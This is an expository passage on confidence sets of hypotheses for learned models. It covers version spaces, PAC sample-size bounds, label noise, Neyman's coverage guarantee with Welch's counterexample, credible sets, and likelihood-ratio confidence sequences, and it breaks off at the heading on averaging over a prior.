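# Confidence sets of hypotheses for learned models

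## Hypothesis classes, true hypotheses and what data can rule out

A confidence set of hypotheses is the set of candidate models that a learner keeps after seeing data, under a rule that keeps the true model with a stated probability. Limited data usually leave many models that fit about equally well but disagree on cases outside the data. Ordinary training returns a single model, which gives no sign of this disagreement, but a confidence set preserves it. The idea extends the statistical confidence interval, which gives a range for one unknown number, to whole models. It also has a precursor in machine learning, Mitchell's version space. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) gives an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discusses it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

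### The vocabulary

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the subject in *Understanding Machine Learning* with the example of papayas. An instance is a papaya with a certain colour and softness, and its label is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if not. A *hypothesis* is a function that takes an instance and returns a prediction, for example "tasty if the softness is at least 6 out of 10". The *hypothesis class*, written H, is the collection of hypotheses from which the learner may choose, such as 1,000 rules of this kind, each with a different cut-off. The number of hypotheses in H is written |H|. *Valid Inference for Machine Learning Model Parameters* (Dey and Williams, 2023) treats each setting of all the weights and biases in a neural network as one hypothesis.

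*Loss* measures how bad one prediction is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The squared loss of a forecast of 20 degrees is 9 if the temperature reaches 23. *Risk* is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the data, so a rule that mislabels 5% of all papayas has a risk of 0.05 under the 0–1 loss (often called its "error"). *Empirical risk* is the average loss on the data, so a rule that mislabels 3 of 60 papayas has an empirical risk of 0.05. The learner can compute the empirical risk of any hypothesis but cannot observe its risk.

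A hypothesis that gives probabilities can also be scored by its *likelihood*, the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that it assigns to the data that actually occurred. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the hypothesis "heads with probability 0.7" gives that exact sequence a probability of about 0.0022, and "heads with probability 0.5" gives it about 0.0010. The *maximum-likelihood fit* is the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, here 0.7. The *least-squares fit* is the hypothesis with the smallest sum of squared errors. Among constant predictions for the observations 2, 4 and 9, it is their mean, 5. When the noise is normal with the same spread everywhere, the two methods pick the same hypothesis.

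The *true hypothesis* is the member of the class that generated the data, perhaps with random noise. *Realizability* is the assumption that such a member exists. It holds for the papaya rules if tastiness begins at one of the 1,000 cut-offs, and it fails if colour matters too. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls the noise-free form of the assumption "very strong", and it is doubtful for most learned models. Without realizability, the usual target is the best-in-class hypothesis, the member with the lowest risk. The rest of this section assumes realizability because it makes the logic of elimination easier to follow.

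### Elimination without noise

When the labels contain no noise, the *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in H that label every example correctly. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) starts from this definition, almost half a century after Mitchell introduced it. Under realizability, the true hypothesis is in H and makes no errors on noise-free data, so it stays in the version space however many examples arrive.

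Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a small example. A learner predicts which articles a user will read from four yes-or-no features: whether the article is about crime, is academic, is local and is about music. The class consists of conjunctions, such as "crime and not local". A conjunction can include each feature, include its negation or leave it out, which makes 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions, and a rule that is never satisfied brings the total to 82. Five articles reduce the class as follows.

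| Article | Read? | Conjunctions left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 82 |
| crime, not academic, not local, music | yes | 16 |
| crime, not academic, not local, not music | yes | 8 |
| not crime, academic, not local | no | 6 |
| not crime, not academic, local | no | 5 |
| crime, academic, not local | yes | 2 |

The remaining hypotheses are "crime" and "crime and not local". Their predictions differ only on local crime stories, so the learner can predict with confidence on every other article, including kinds of article it has never seen.

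That confidence comes from the class as much as from the data. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 kinds of article and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible reading rules. If the class had contained all of them, five articles would have left 2¹¹ = 2,048, and exactly half of these would predict "read" for any unseen kind of article. When a class rules out nothing in advance, the data give no information about new cases. Sterkenburg likewise argues that learning guarantees in general are relative to a chosen class, and that the choice has to draw on prior knowledge.

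### How many examples are enough

The true hypothesis stays in the version space, but bad hypotheses that fit the data by chance may stay too. A short calculation bounds the probability of this. The same textbook gives the calculation in full under *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, the name for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error.

Call a hypothesis bad if its risk exceeds ε. It labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, and the chance that at least one of them survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"). Hence

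P(some bad hypothesis survives) ≤ |H| e^(−εm).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

From then on, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving hypothesis has a risk of at most ε. For |H| = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 20 × (6.91 + 3.00), or about 198 examples. For a million hypotheses, it gives about 336. Halving ε doubles the number of examples, while dividing δ by ten adds only about 46 when ε = 0.05.

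As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the argument does not have to estimate every hypothesis's error. It only has to show that a bad one is unlikely to fit all the examples by luck. It also does not depend on how the learner searches. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, stressed that anyone who finds a sufficiently short conjunction that fits a large enough sample may trust it, however they found it.

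Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, apply this reasoning to short computer programs. There are about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters over a 128-symbol alphabet. Their version of the bound implies that, with 95% probability, a program of that length that fits about 1,140 examples has at most 5% error. There are too many strings to check them all, so they ask a language model for candidates, then run each one and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. On tasks such as testing whether a number is prime, this often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. However, this kind of search finds one good program, not all the others that fit equally well. Finding the whole set is computationally harder, and for large models this is the main practical obstacle.

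A class can also be too large for the statistical guarantee to be useful. For 30 yes-or-no features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Poole and Mackworth calculate in their textbook a sample size of 752 for conjunctions and almost 15 billion for the class of all Boolean functions, although only about 1.07 billion distinct instances exist.

The number of hypotheses is a crude measure of a class, however, because it treats each one as a separate chance for bad luck. In the papaya example, every bad cut-off above the true one mislabels all the fruit that the nearest bad cut-off mislabels, so if any of them survives, the nearest does too. The same holds below the true cut-off. We therefore need to rule out only the nearest bad cut-off on each side, and (1/ε) ln(2/δ), or about 74 examples, suffice for a thousand cut-offs or a billion. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|H| with a quantity that accounts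 for this overlap. The best known is the VC dimension d, the largest number of instances that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cut-off rules. *Realizable Active Learning Notes* (Jamieson, 2010) restates a theorem of Vapnik's that bounds the risk of every surviving hypothesis after n examples by a quantity of order (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

The δ in these formulas is the probability that a bad hypothesis remains in the set. A confidence set instead needs a bound on the probability of excluding the true hypothesis, and noise-free data can never exclude it.

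### Noise and the need for slack

Label noise can quickly rule out the true hypothesis. In the standard model of random classification noise, each label is flipped independently with probability η. The true hypothesis then passes the zero-error rule only if none of the m labels is flipped, which has probability (1 − η)^m. With 198 examples, this probability is about 14% for η = 0.01 and less than one in a billion for η = 0.1, and it falls further as m grows. In the reading example, one report that the user read a music article with no crime in it would empty the version space, and the learner could not tell whether the report or the class was wrong.

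Comparison between hypotheses survives the noise, even though perfection does not. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, goes through the two ways in which a hypothesis with risk R can disagree with a noisy label. Either the label is right and the hypothesis wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the hypothesis right, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

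disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)R.

Since η is below one half, a hypothesis with a higher risk also has a higher expected disagreement with the noisy data, but the noise multiplies the gap between hypotheses by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.1, the true hypothesis is expected to disagree with 10% of labels and a hypothesis of risk 0.05 with 14%. On 198 examples that is about 20 disagreements against 28, and chance alone moves the true hypothesis's count by about four in either direction. Among a thousand hypotheses, one with higher risk may well fit the data better than the true one.

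The remedy is to keep every hypothesis whose fit is close enough to the best fit found. The permitted shortfall is the *radius* of the set. Because it is measured from the best fit and not from zero, the learner need not know η. Dey and Williams define a set of this form as all hypotheses whose empirical risk is within a tolerance of the minimum. Their proof requires the empirical risk of every hypothesis to be within half the tolerance of its expected value. The true hypothesis then stays in the set even if its empirical risk is above its expected value by half the tolerance and that of the best-fitting hypothesis is below its expected value by the same amount.

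For the thousand rules and 198 examples, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far an average strays from its expectation) and the union bound put every empirical risk within about 0.164 of its expected value with probability 95%. The radius is therefore about 0.33, so the confidence set keeps rules that make up to about 65 more errors than the best rule. With a tenth of the labels flipped, rules with a risk of up to roughly 0.4 will tend to stay in the set, whereas the same number of clean examples would have removed every rule with a risk above 0.05.

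More data shrinks the allowance, but slowly. Diochnos presents a theorem of Angluin and Laird that m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) examples ensure that the best-fitting hypothesis has a risk below ε. In the running example with η = 0.1, the bound is about 13,250 examples. Part of the increase from 198 comes from the proof, which estimates every hypothesis's disagreement rate to a fixed accuracy and would require about 8,500 examples even as η approached zero. Laird found a better bound. Much of the work on confidence sets tries to reduce this excess by finding measures of fit and proofs that give a smaller radius for the same data.

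More data also cannot overcome some kinds of noise. Diochnos reproduces a result of Kearns and Li for an adversary who may replace each example, both instance and label, with probability η. Suppose two hypotheses differ only on one instance, which appears with probability ε. An adversary who keeps inserting that instance with the wrong label can make both labels equally frequent once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.8% for ε = 0.05. The data then look the same whichever hypothesis is true. Data can rule out a hypothesis only if they would be improbable under it, so a set that must keep the true hypothesis has to keep both, however much data is collected.

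### The four choices

Anyone who builds a confidence set must choose a hypothesis class, a measure of fit, a radius and a failure probability δ, which is the largest allowed probability that the set does not contain its target. The version space is the special case with a radius of zero.

| Choice | Version space, clean labels | Set for the noisy papaya labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | 1,000 cut-off rules | the same 1,000 rules |
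| Measure of fit | errors on the data | share of errors on the data |
| Radius (β) | 0 | 0.33 above the lowest share |
| Failure probability (δ) | 0 | 0.05 |

The radius is the least free of the four. Once the class, the measure of fit, the data and δ are fixed, theory gives a value that is large enough, and justifying a smaller one requires a better proof or a stronger assumption about the noise. Choosing a more cautious δ increases the radius only slightly. In the papaya example, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the radius from 0.33 to 0.35.

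## What a coverage guarantee says and what it does not

In the papaya example, δ = 0.05 describes the procedure that produced the set of retained rules. It does not mean that 5% of those rules are wrong, or that the set has a 95% chance of containing the true rule once the labels have been observed.

### The definition

Let D be the data and C(D) the set of hypotheses that a procedure returns for them. The procedure has coverage of at least 1 − δ if

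P_h*(h* ∈ C(D)) ≥ 1 − δ for every h* in H.

The subscript means that h* generated the data. The true hypothesis h* is fixed, but the sample D is random, and so is the set C(D) computed from it. Since the learner does not know which member of H is the true one, the inequality has to hold for each member. If papayas become tasty at a softness of 3, the set must contain the cut-off 3 for at least 95% of possible samples, and the same must hold for every other cut-off in the class. A procedure with 99% coverage for most cut-offs but 80% for one does not qualify, even if nobody expects that one to be true.

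The definition goes back to Neyman (1937). *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* deals with intervals for a single unknown number, but the same logic applies to any class of hypotheses. Neyman insisted on distinguishing random variables from unknown constants. The thousandth decimal of π was unknown to him but not random, because its value does not depend on the result of any experiment. The true hypothesis is also an unknown constant.

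Neyman told the practical statistician to collect the data, compute the limits, and state that the true value lies between them. With 99% coverage, about 99% of such statements will be correct in the long run, even if each concerns a different problem with its own unknown and its own kind of data. Neyman compared the designer of the procedure to the organiser of a game of chance in which gamblers may bet however they like, but the bank's chance of winning stays the same.

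He also showed how to build such a procedure. For every hypothesis h, the procedure uses a region A(h) of possible data sets that has probability at least 1 − δ if h is true. It keeps the hypotheses whose regions contain the observed data. The true hypothesis h* is excluded only if the data fall outside A(h*), which happens with probability at most δ. Equivalently, the set consists of the hypotheses that a significance test with a false-alarm rate of at most δ does not reject. There are many ways to choose the regions, so procedures with the same coverage can return very different sets.

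### Before the data and after them

Suppose a procedure with 99% coverage has returned the limits 1 and 2. Neyman asked whether the true value now lies between 1 and 2 with probability 99%, and answered "obviously in the negative". The limits and the true value are constants by then, so the probability is either 0 or 1, and the statistician does not know which. The distinction matters because in some cases the data show that the original percentage no longer applies.

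The standard example comes from Welch (1939), *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location*. Two independent draws are made from the uniform distribution on (θ − ½, θ + ½), where θ is unknown, and the interval between them is the confidence set. Both draws fall below θ with probability ¼, and both fall above it with probability ¼, so the interval contains θ with probability 50%, whatever θ is.

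The chance that the interval contains θ depends on the gap g between the draws. Two draws on the same side of θ cannot be more than ½ apart, so if g exceeds ½, θ must lie between them. If g is smaller, the lower draw is equally likely to be anywhere from θ − ½ to θ + ½ − g, a range of length 1 − g. The interval contains θ only if the lower draw is below θ by less than g, which has probability g/(1 − g).

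| Gap g (length of the interval) | Length of the range where θ can still lie | Chance that the interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% |

The gap between the two draws exceeds ½ in a quarter of samples, and the interval then always contains θ. In the other three quarters, it contains θ a third of the time. The average is 50%, as guaranteed, but that figure describes most individual samples poorly. The interval's length is also misleading. Since θ must lie within ½ of both draws, a wide gap restricts θ to a narrow range, so the interval is longest when the data determine θ most precisely.

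Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, retell the example as a rescue. A submarine ten metres long releases two bubbles from random points along its hull, and the rescuers have to find the hatch at its midpoint. When the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the 50% interval has only about a 5% chance of containing the hatch. Removing impossible positions from the long intervals shortens them but makes them harder to interpret. After trimming, an interval from 1 to 1.5 metres can come from bubbles at 1 and 1.5, in which case it probably misses the hatch, or from bubbles at −3.5 and 6, in which case it certainly contains it. Morey and colleagues use the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for transferring the coverage of a procedure to a particular interval. They also warn against treating a narrow interval as precise knowledge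 or the values inside it as the likely ones. They recommend Bayesian credible intervals instead.

*In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (Mayo, 1981) had answered a similar complaint decades earlier. It discusses a single draw X from the uniform distribution between 0 and θ. The interval from X to 20X has 95% coverage, so X = 10 gives 10 to 200. If the statistician also knows that θ is at most 15, the interval shrinks to 10 to 15, which is certain to contain θ and adds nothing to what the statistician already knew. Mayo replies that it is still a 95% interval, because the percentage measures the "initial precision" of the procedure and not a degree of belief in the result. She adds that a statistician who knows the upper limit should use a different procedure, which estimates only the lower limit and gives 10.53 to 15. Her defence is consistent, but someone who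 has to act on one interval still has no number for how far to trust it. By recommending a different procedure, she also in effect admits that correct coverage does not make a procedure good.

Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, objects to the examples themselves. He examines a simplified version of Welch's example, in which each of two draws equals θ − 1 or θ + 1 with equal probability. The proposed set is the midpoint if the draws differ, and the first draw minus 1 if they agree. It has 75% coverage overall, but it is always right when the draws differ and right half the time when they agree. Spanos calls the example "rigged" because the possible data depend on θ, so the data can reveal θ by logic alone. He also objects that no optimality criterion supports this set, and that the 75% depends on illegitimate probabilities for θ.

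The last criticism is wrong because, for any fixed θ, three of the four equally likely samples give the right answer, so the calculation needs no probabilities for θ. It is also common in machine learning for the possible data to depend on the truth. With clean labels, every cut-off rule makes some labelled samples impossible, and the version space relies on this. The problem persists in more regular models. Morey and colleagues cite results showing that even for Student's t interval, the textbook interval for a mean, wider intervals contain the truth more often.

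Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, study when the percentage does carry over to the observed set. They call a feature of the data relevant if coverage among samples with that feature differs from overall coverage by at least some fixed amount, in the same direction for every θ. Welch's gap g is such a feature, so anyone who offered bets on the interval at 50% would lose money to an opponent who looked at g first. They prove that, for a single continuous parameter and under regularity conditions, no relevant feature exists if the confidence comes from the full likelihood, meaning the likelihood of all the data and not of a summary that leaves out information.

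In Welch's example, the central half of the range where θ can still lie avoids this defect, because it contains θ with probability 50% at every gap. However, its average length is one third, compared with one quarter for the trimmed version of Welch's interval. By Neyman's standard, a procedure is better if it excludes false values more often, so the trimmed interval is better, even though it contains θ with probability 5% at some gaps and 100% at others.

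Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, finds Neyman's refusal too strict. Lee argues that a model that gives probabilities before an event can also give them afterwards, as long as nobody has seen the outcome. For example, a doctor whose patient tests positive for flu can compute an 81% probability that she has it, even though she either has it or does not. The doctor uses the test's sensitivity (75%), its specificity (98%) and the share of patients with flu (10%). However, that share amounts to a distribution over the possible truths, and confidence procedures do not use one.

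*Confidence as Forecast* (2026) examines what number a person should report if scored on predicting whether one interval covers. In Welch's example, a constant forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while a forecaster who looks at the gap and uses the chances in the table gets about 0.11. So 1 − δ is a sensible forecast only for someone with no other information about whether this particular set succeeded. A system that builds thousands of sets can rely on coverage if the total number of failures is what matters. If a decision rests on a single set, it is worth checking whether some visible feature of the data, such as the size of the set, predicts failure.

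### Coverage alone is cheap

Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, mention two useless ways to obtain coverage. One is to take the whole class, which always contains the truth. The other is to select a fraction 1 − δ of the class at random, which contains the truth with probability 1 − δ. A learner could ignore the papayas, draw 950 of the 1,000 rules at random and correctly call the result a 95% confidence set. Morey and colleagues give a 50% example for the mean of a population, in which the set is all real numbers if the first of two observations is the larger one and empty otherwise.

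These procedures fail on a different probability, the chance that the set contains a particular false hypothesis h′:

P_h*(h′ ∈ C(D)), where h′ ≠ h*.

The draw from the hat includes each false rule with probability 95%, the same as the true rule, so membership in the set gives no information about whether a rule is true. A useful procedure includes the true rule with high probability and every false one with low probability. Statisticians call the probability that a procedure excludes a false hypothesis its *power* against that hypothesis.

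The number of hypotheses in the set is only a rough guide to its usefulness. A set of a million models that make nearly the same predictions may be more informative than a set of two that contradict each other. The set's *width*, the largest disagreement between its members about a given prediction, is a better measure for many purposes.

The definition also lets a set be larger than necessary, because it requires coverage of at least 95%, not exactly 95%. The set for the noisy papaya labels includes rules that make up to about 65 more errors than the best rule. The true rule makes only about 20 errors, so it can't make more than about 20 more than the best rule. It is therefore almost always in the set, and the real coverage is close to 100%.

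### The choice of target

So far the target has been one true hypothesis, which requires realizability. Even then, more than one hypothesis may be true. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. A layer with ten hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 such arrangements, and they can't be told apart with any amount of data. Other hypotheses agree only on the inputs that occur. In the reading example, if local crime stories never appear, "crime" and "crime and not local" will always fit equally well.

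The target is then the whole group of hypotheses that predict the same data. The guarantee can be either that each member of the group is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, or that all members are in it at once with at least that probability. These two versions are equivalent if the procedure scores hypotheses only by their fit to the data, because hypotheses with equal predictions then get equal scores and are all included or all excluded. The versions differ when the learner stores only a sample of models, which may include one network that computes the true function and omit millions of equivalent ones. The omission matters to a user who wants to interpret individual weights, but not to one who only wants predictions.

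When no hypothesis in the class is true, the target can be the best-in-class hypothesis. Dey and Williams choose this target, and their guarantee needs independent draws from one source and a hypothesis with the lowest risk, but not a true one. The conclusion is weaker too, because the target can make errors and can change with the population. Suppose yellow papayas are tasty from a softness of 4 and green ones from 8, softness is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the class contains only single cut-offs. If 70% of the fruit is yellow, the best cut-off is 4, which still mislabels 12% of all papayas. If the market changes to 70% green, the best cut-off becomes 8. A set that covered the old target is not guaranteed to cover the new one, even though papayas ripen as before. The target also depends on the loss. Among constant predictions, the best-in-class hypothesis is the mean under squared loss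 and the median under absolute loss.

### One sample size or all of them

The guarantee of Dey and Williams holds at a sample size fixed in advance. A guarantee at each separate sample size is too weak for the many learners that update their set after every observation and stop when it looks small enough. Suppose a statistician computes an ordinary 95% interval for the mean of normal data with known spread at ten equally spaced points as the data come in. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the mean is about 19%, and this chance approaches 100% if the statistician keeps computing intervals indefinitely.

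Kirschner and colleagues therefore require a *confidence sequence*, a series of sets C₁, C₂, … such that

P(h* ∈ C_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ limits the chance of even one failure over the whole run. The guarantee holds however often the learner checks the set and whatever its reason for stopping, including the results so far. Their construction uses an inequality for likelihood ratios that holds at all sample sizes at once, and it also allows the learner's next input to depend on everything seen so far. This matters in experiments and in reinforcement learning, where the current set often determines what the learner tries next. At any one sample size, the set is usually somewhat larger than one guaranteed only for that size.

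### Credible sets

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the class and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. Given the prior and the model, the Bayesian can then say that the truth lies in this particular set with probability 95%, the statement Neyman refused to make.

A 95% credible set need not contain the truth 95% of the time under every hypothesis. Suppose that a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and that the prior gives the biased coin a probability of 1%. After one toss, the biased coin's posterior probability is at most 1.8%, so the smallest 95% credible set contains only the fair coin, whether the toss lands heads or tails. The set therefore always misses the truth when the coin is biased, although it is right 99% of the time averaged over the prior. A 95% confidence procedure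 would have to include the truth at least 95% of the time even when the coin is biased.

If the truth is actually drawn from the prior, the average is a meaningful frequency. Neyman called the Bayesian solution "theoretically perfect" for such cases but thought them exceptional, because the unknown is generally a constant and, even when it is random, its distribution is usually unknown. He also pointed out that if the prior is chosen on intuitive grounds, the posterior probability need not match any long-run frequency. Kirschner and colleagues say that credible sets do not have coverage in general, and that the Bayesian reading arguably needs a truth sampled from the prior. That assumption is hard to defend for the weights of a neural network, where modellers often choose a prior for convenience.

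Confidence sets and credible sets sometimes coincide. The central half of the possible range in Welch's example is a 50% credible set under a flat prior and also has 50% coverage. But each procedure needs its own proof of such agreement. Morey and colleagues accept this and still prefer credible sets, because they care about what is reasonable to believe after seeing the data. Coverage is the safer requirement for a learner that must limit its failures under any truth in the class, including one that its designers thought unlikely.

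### What inclusion and exclusion license

When Neyman first presented his theory in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley remarked that we know only that either an improbable event has occurred or the true value is within the limits. Morey and colleagues quote this as an early criticism, but it also accurately describes what exclusion means. Either the excluded hypothesis is false, or the data belong to the fraction δ of samples for which the procedure excludes the true one. Neyman noted a third possibility in a footnote, that the data may not follow the assumed probability law. If the hypothesis class is wrong, the noise is heavier than assumed or the examples are not independent, the procedure can exclude a good hypothesis far more often than δ allows.

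A small set may therefore be a sign that the model fits poorly. The blog post *Why it doesn’t make sense in general to form confidence intervals* (2013) recalls a model from the literature that fitted the author's data so badly that a test rejected every parameter value, which left the confidence interval empty. Had the model only just fitted, the interval would have been tiny and would have looked like precise knowledge. Morey and colleagues show the same effect in a common interval for the share of variance that a treatment explains. With three groups of ten people and group averages that are unusually alike, the 68% interval runs from 0 to 0.01. If the averages are slightly more alike, the interval is empty, but raising the confidence level to 70% makes it non-empty again. A set that measures its radius from the best fit can never be empty, because it always contains the best-fitting hypothesis.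 An empty set therefore can't warn of a poor fit, and the builder has to check separately whether even the best hypothesis fits.

Inclusion in the set supports a weaker conclusion than exclusion does. A hypothesis stays in the set because the evidence against it was too weak to exclude it, which is not evidence that it is true. If 300 cut-offs remain and they all make different predictions, at most one is the true rule. Morey and colleagues cite Mayo and Spanos, who use the term "fallacy of acceptance" for accepting a value merely because it lies inside the interval.

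The guarantee does support claims about all the members together. If every retained rule labels a certain papaya tasty, the true rule does too, provided it is in the set. That same condition makes every other unanimous prediction correct, so no adjustment is needed for the number of papayas considered. Over repeated data sets, the chance that any unanimous prediction contradicts the true rule is at most δ.

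## Building the set from likelihoods

When each hypothesis gives probabilities, the log-likelihood is a natural measure of fit, and a short proof then gives the radius. A coin will serve as the example throughout. It lands heads with an unknown probability θ, its bias, and the hypothesis class Θ contains the nine values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. In 100 tosses it lands heads 62 times. The log-likelihood of θ is then

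ℓ(θ) = 62 ln θ + 38 ln(1 − θ).

If one hypothesis has a log-likelihood 1 higher than another, it gives the observed tosses e ≈ 2.7 times the probability. With θ̂ for the best-fitting member of the class, the rule for a finite class is

keep θ if ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ̂) − ln(|Θ|/δ).

For nine hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the radius is ln 180 = 5.19.

| Bias θ | Log-likelihood | Gap to the best | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
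| 0.4 | −76.22 | 9.73 | no |
| 0.5 | −69.31 | 2.82 | yes |
| 0.6 | −66.49 | 0 | yes |
| 0.7 | −67.86 | 1.37 | yes |
| 0.8 | −74.99 | 8.50 | no |

The other four biases have gaps above 21, so the confidence set is {0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. An ordinary significance test would reject the fair coin, because a fair coin tossed 100 times lands this far from 50 heads only 2.1% of the time. The set still contains 0.5 because its guarantee covers every sample size at once, not just 100 tosses.

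### Why the true bias stays in the set

The proof compares the truth with one rival at a time. Suppose that the coin is fair and that the rival, fixed before the first toss, is 0.6. Start a score at 1. After each toss, multiply it by the probability of the outcome under the rival, divided by its probability under the truth. Heads multiply the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and tails by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A fair coin produces both equally often, so the average factor is exactly 1. After t tosses the score equals the likelihood ratio

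R_t = p(y₁, …, y_t | 0.6) / p(y₁, …, y_t | 0.5).

Probabilists call a process a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value. The likelihood ratio of any fixed rival ν to the truth θ* has this property, because the expected factor is

Σ_y p(y | θ*) × p(y | ν) / p(y | θ*) = Σ_y p(y | ν) = 1.

The calculation conditions on the past, so it also holds when an experimenter chooses each input after looking at earlier results.

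Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how high such a process can ever climb. If it starts at 1 and is never negative, then for any c > 1

P(R_t ≥ c for some t ≥ 1) ≤ 1/c.

A gambler enters a fair game with 1 euro, cannot go into debt and stops as soon as she has at least c euros. Her expected fortune remains 1 euro however long she plays. If she reaches c with probability q, that outcome contributes at least cq to the expectation, so q cannot exceed 1/c. Markov's inequality gives this bound at one fixed time, and Ville's inequality extends it to all times. With c = 20, a fair coin has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a likelihood ratio of 20 or more in favor of the rival 0.6 over the true 0.5. After the 62 heads, the ratio is 16.9.

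The learner does not know in advance which rival will fit best, so the last step gives each one an equal share δ/|Θ| of the failure probability. This raises c from 20 to |Θ|/δ = 180. By the union bound, the probability that any rival ever reaches 180 times the likelihood of the truth is at most δ. If none does, the best-fitting hypothesis always leads the truth by less than ln 180 in log-likelihood, so the true bias never leaves the set. The truth has only eight rivals, so a slightly smaller radius of ln 160 ≈ 5.08 would be enough.

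The radius grows slowly with the class, reaching only 7.59 for 99 biases in steps of 0.01. But the bound is loose. With nine biases, a fair coin falls outside the set at the hundredth toss only if it has landed heads at least 67 times or at most 33 times, which has a probability of 0.09%. Part of the unused error allowance covers the other sample sizes. The rest is wasted because the union bound ignores overlap, such as when the same long run of heads favours 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. For a continuous range of biases, |Θ| is infinite, so the learner has to cover the range with a finite grid or drop the union bound.

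### Why the best fit cannot serve as the rival

Ville's inequality does not justify the threshold 1/δ = 20 when the maximum-likelihood fit θ̂ is the only rival, because the learner picks θ̂ after seeing the tosses and the likelihood ratio is then not a martingale. After one toss of a fair coin, the best fit is 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.1 if it landed tails. Either way, θ̂ gave the outcome a probability of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio to the truth is always 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, but the proof requires an average of 1. After two tosses the average is 2.12.

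With a continuous class, the error has no limit. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) examine procedures that estimate unknown transition probabilities, compute an interval, and collect more data if the interval is too wide. They prove that reusing the standard intervals in this way can fail completely. If δ is small enough and the interval is recomputed after every observation, there is a true probability that is certain to fall outside at least one of the intervals. They conclude that most earlier correctness proofs for their problem are invalid.

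In *Efficient computation of mixture confidence sequences in generalized linear models*, Di Caterina, Pace and colleagues (2026) observed the same failure in 10,000 simulated streams of yes-or-no data. Ordinary 90% intervals for one coefficient missed its true value at some point in almost every stream, whereas intervals built by averaging over a prior did so in fewer than 10%.

### Predicting each toss from the earlier ones

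One way to repair the proof is to use only fits that the learner made before seeing the toss in question. Let θ̂_(s−1) be any estimate computed from the first s − 1 observations. The learner uses it to predict observation s, then updates it. At the moment of each toss the estimate is already fixed, so the factor p(y_s | θ̂_(s−1)) / p(y_s | θ*) has an expected value of 1, and the product of these factors is a martingale again. The set is

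keep θ if ℓ_t(θ) ≥ Σ_s ln p(y_s | θ̂_(s−1)) − ln(1/δ),

where ℓ_t is the log-likelihood on the first t observations. The size of the class has disappeared from the formula. It matters only indirectly, because a large class usually makes good early predictions harder. The construction goes back to Herbert Robbins in 1970, and Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, helped to revive it.

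Any estimation method gives coverage, but a bad one gives a large set. If the class allows every bias from 0 to 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate after a first head is 1. This estimate gives tails probability zero, so if the next toss lands tails, the ratio falls to zero and stays there, and the learner can never exclude any hypothesis. Wasserman and colleagues therefore suggest a regularised estimate for small samples. Laplace's rule is a classical choice for coins. It predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The log-probability of the 100 tosses under these predictions is −68.52, whatever their order. Subtracting ln 20 = 3.00 gives a threshold of −71.52, and the set is again {0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. If the class contains all biases between 0 and 1, the set is the interval from 0.461 to 0.763. Kueffner and colleagues show that the set for a single probability is always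 an interval, so a computer can find its two ends by bisection.

This set can be empty, unlike one whose radius is measured from the best fit. Suppose that a coin lands heads 50 times and then tails 50 times, and that the learner always predicts a repeat of the last outcome with probability 0.9. The learner gives the whole sequence a log-probability of −13.3, while the best fixed bias gives it −69.3. The set is therefore empty, a sign that the coin does not have a fixed bias.

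A learner may also intersect all the sets so far, so that a hypothesis stays out once it is excluded. The coverage guarantee still holds, because it already requires the true hypothesis to be in every set.

### Averaging over a prior

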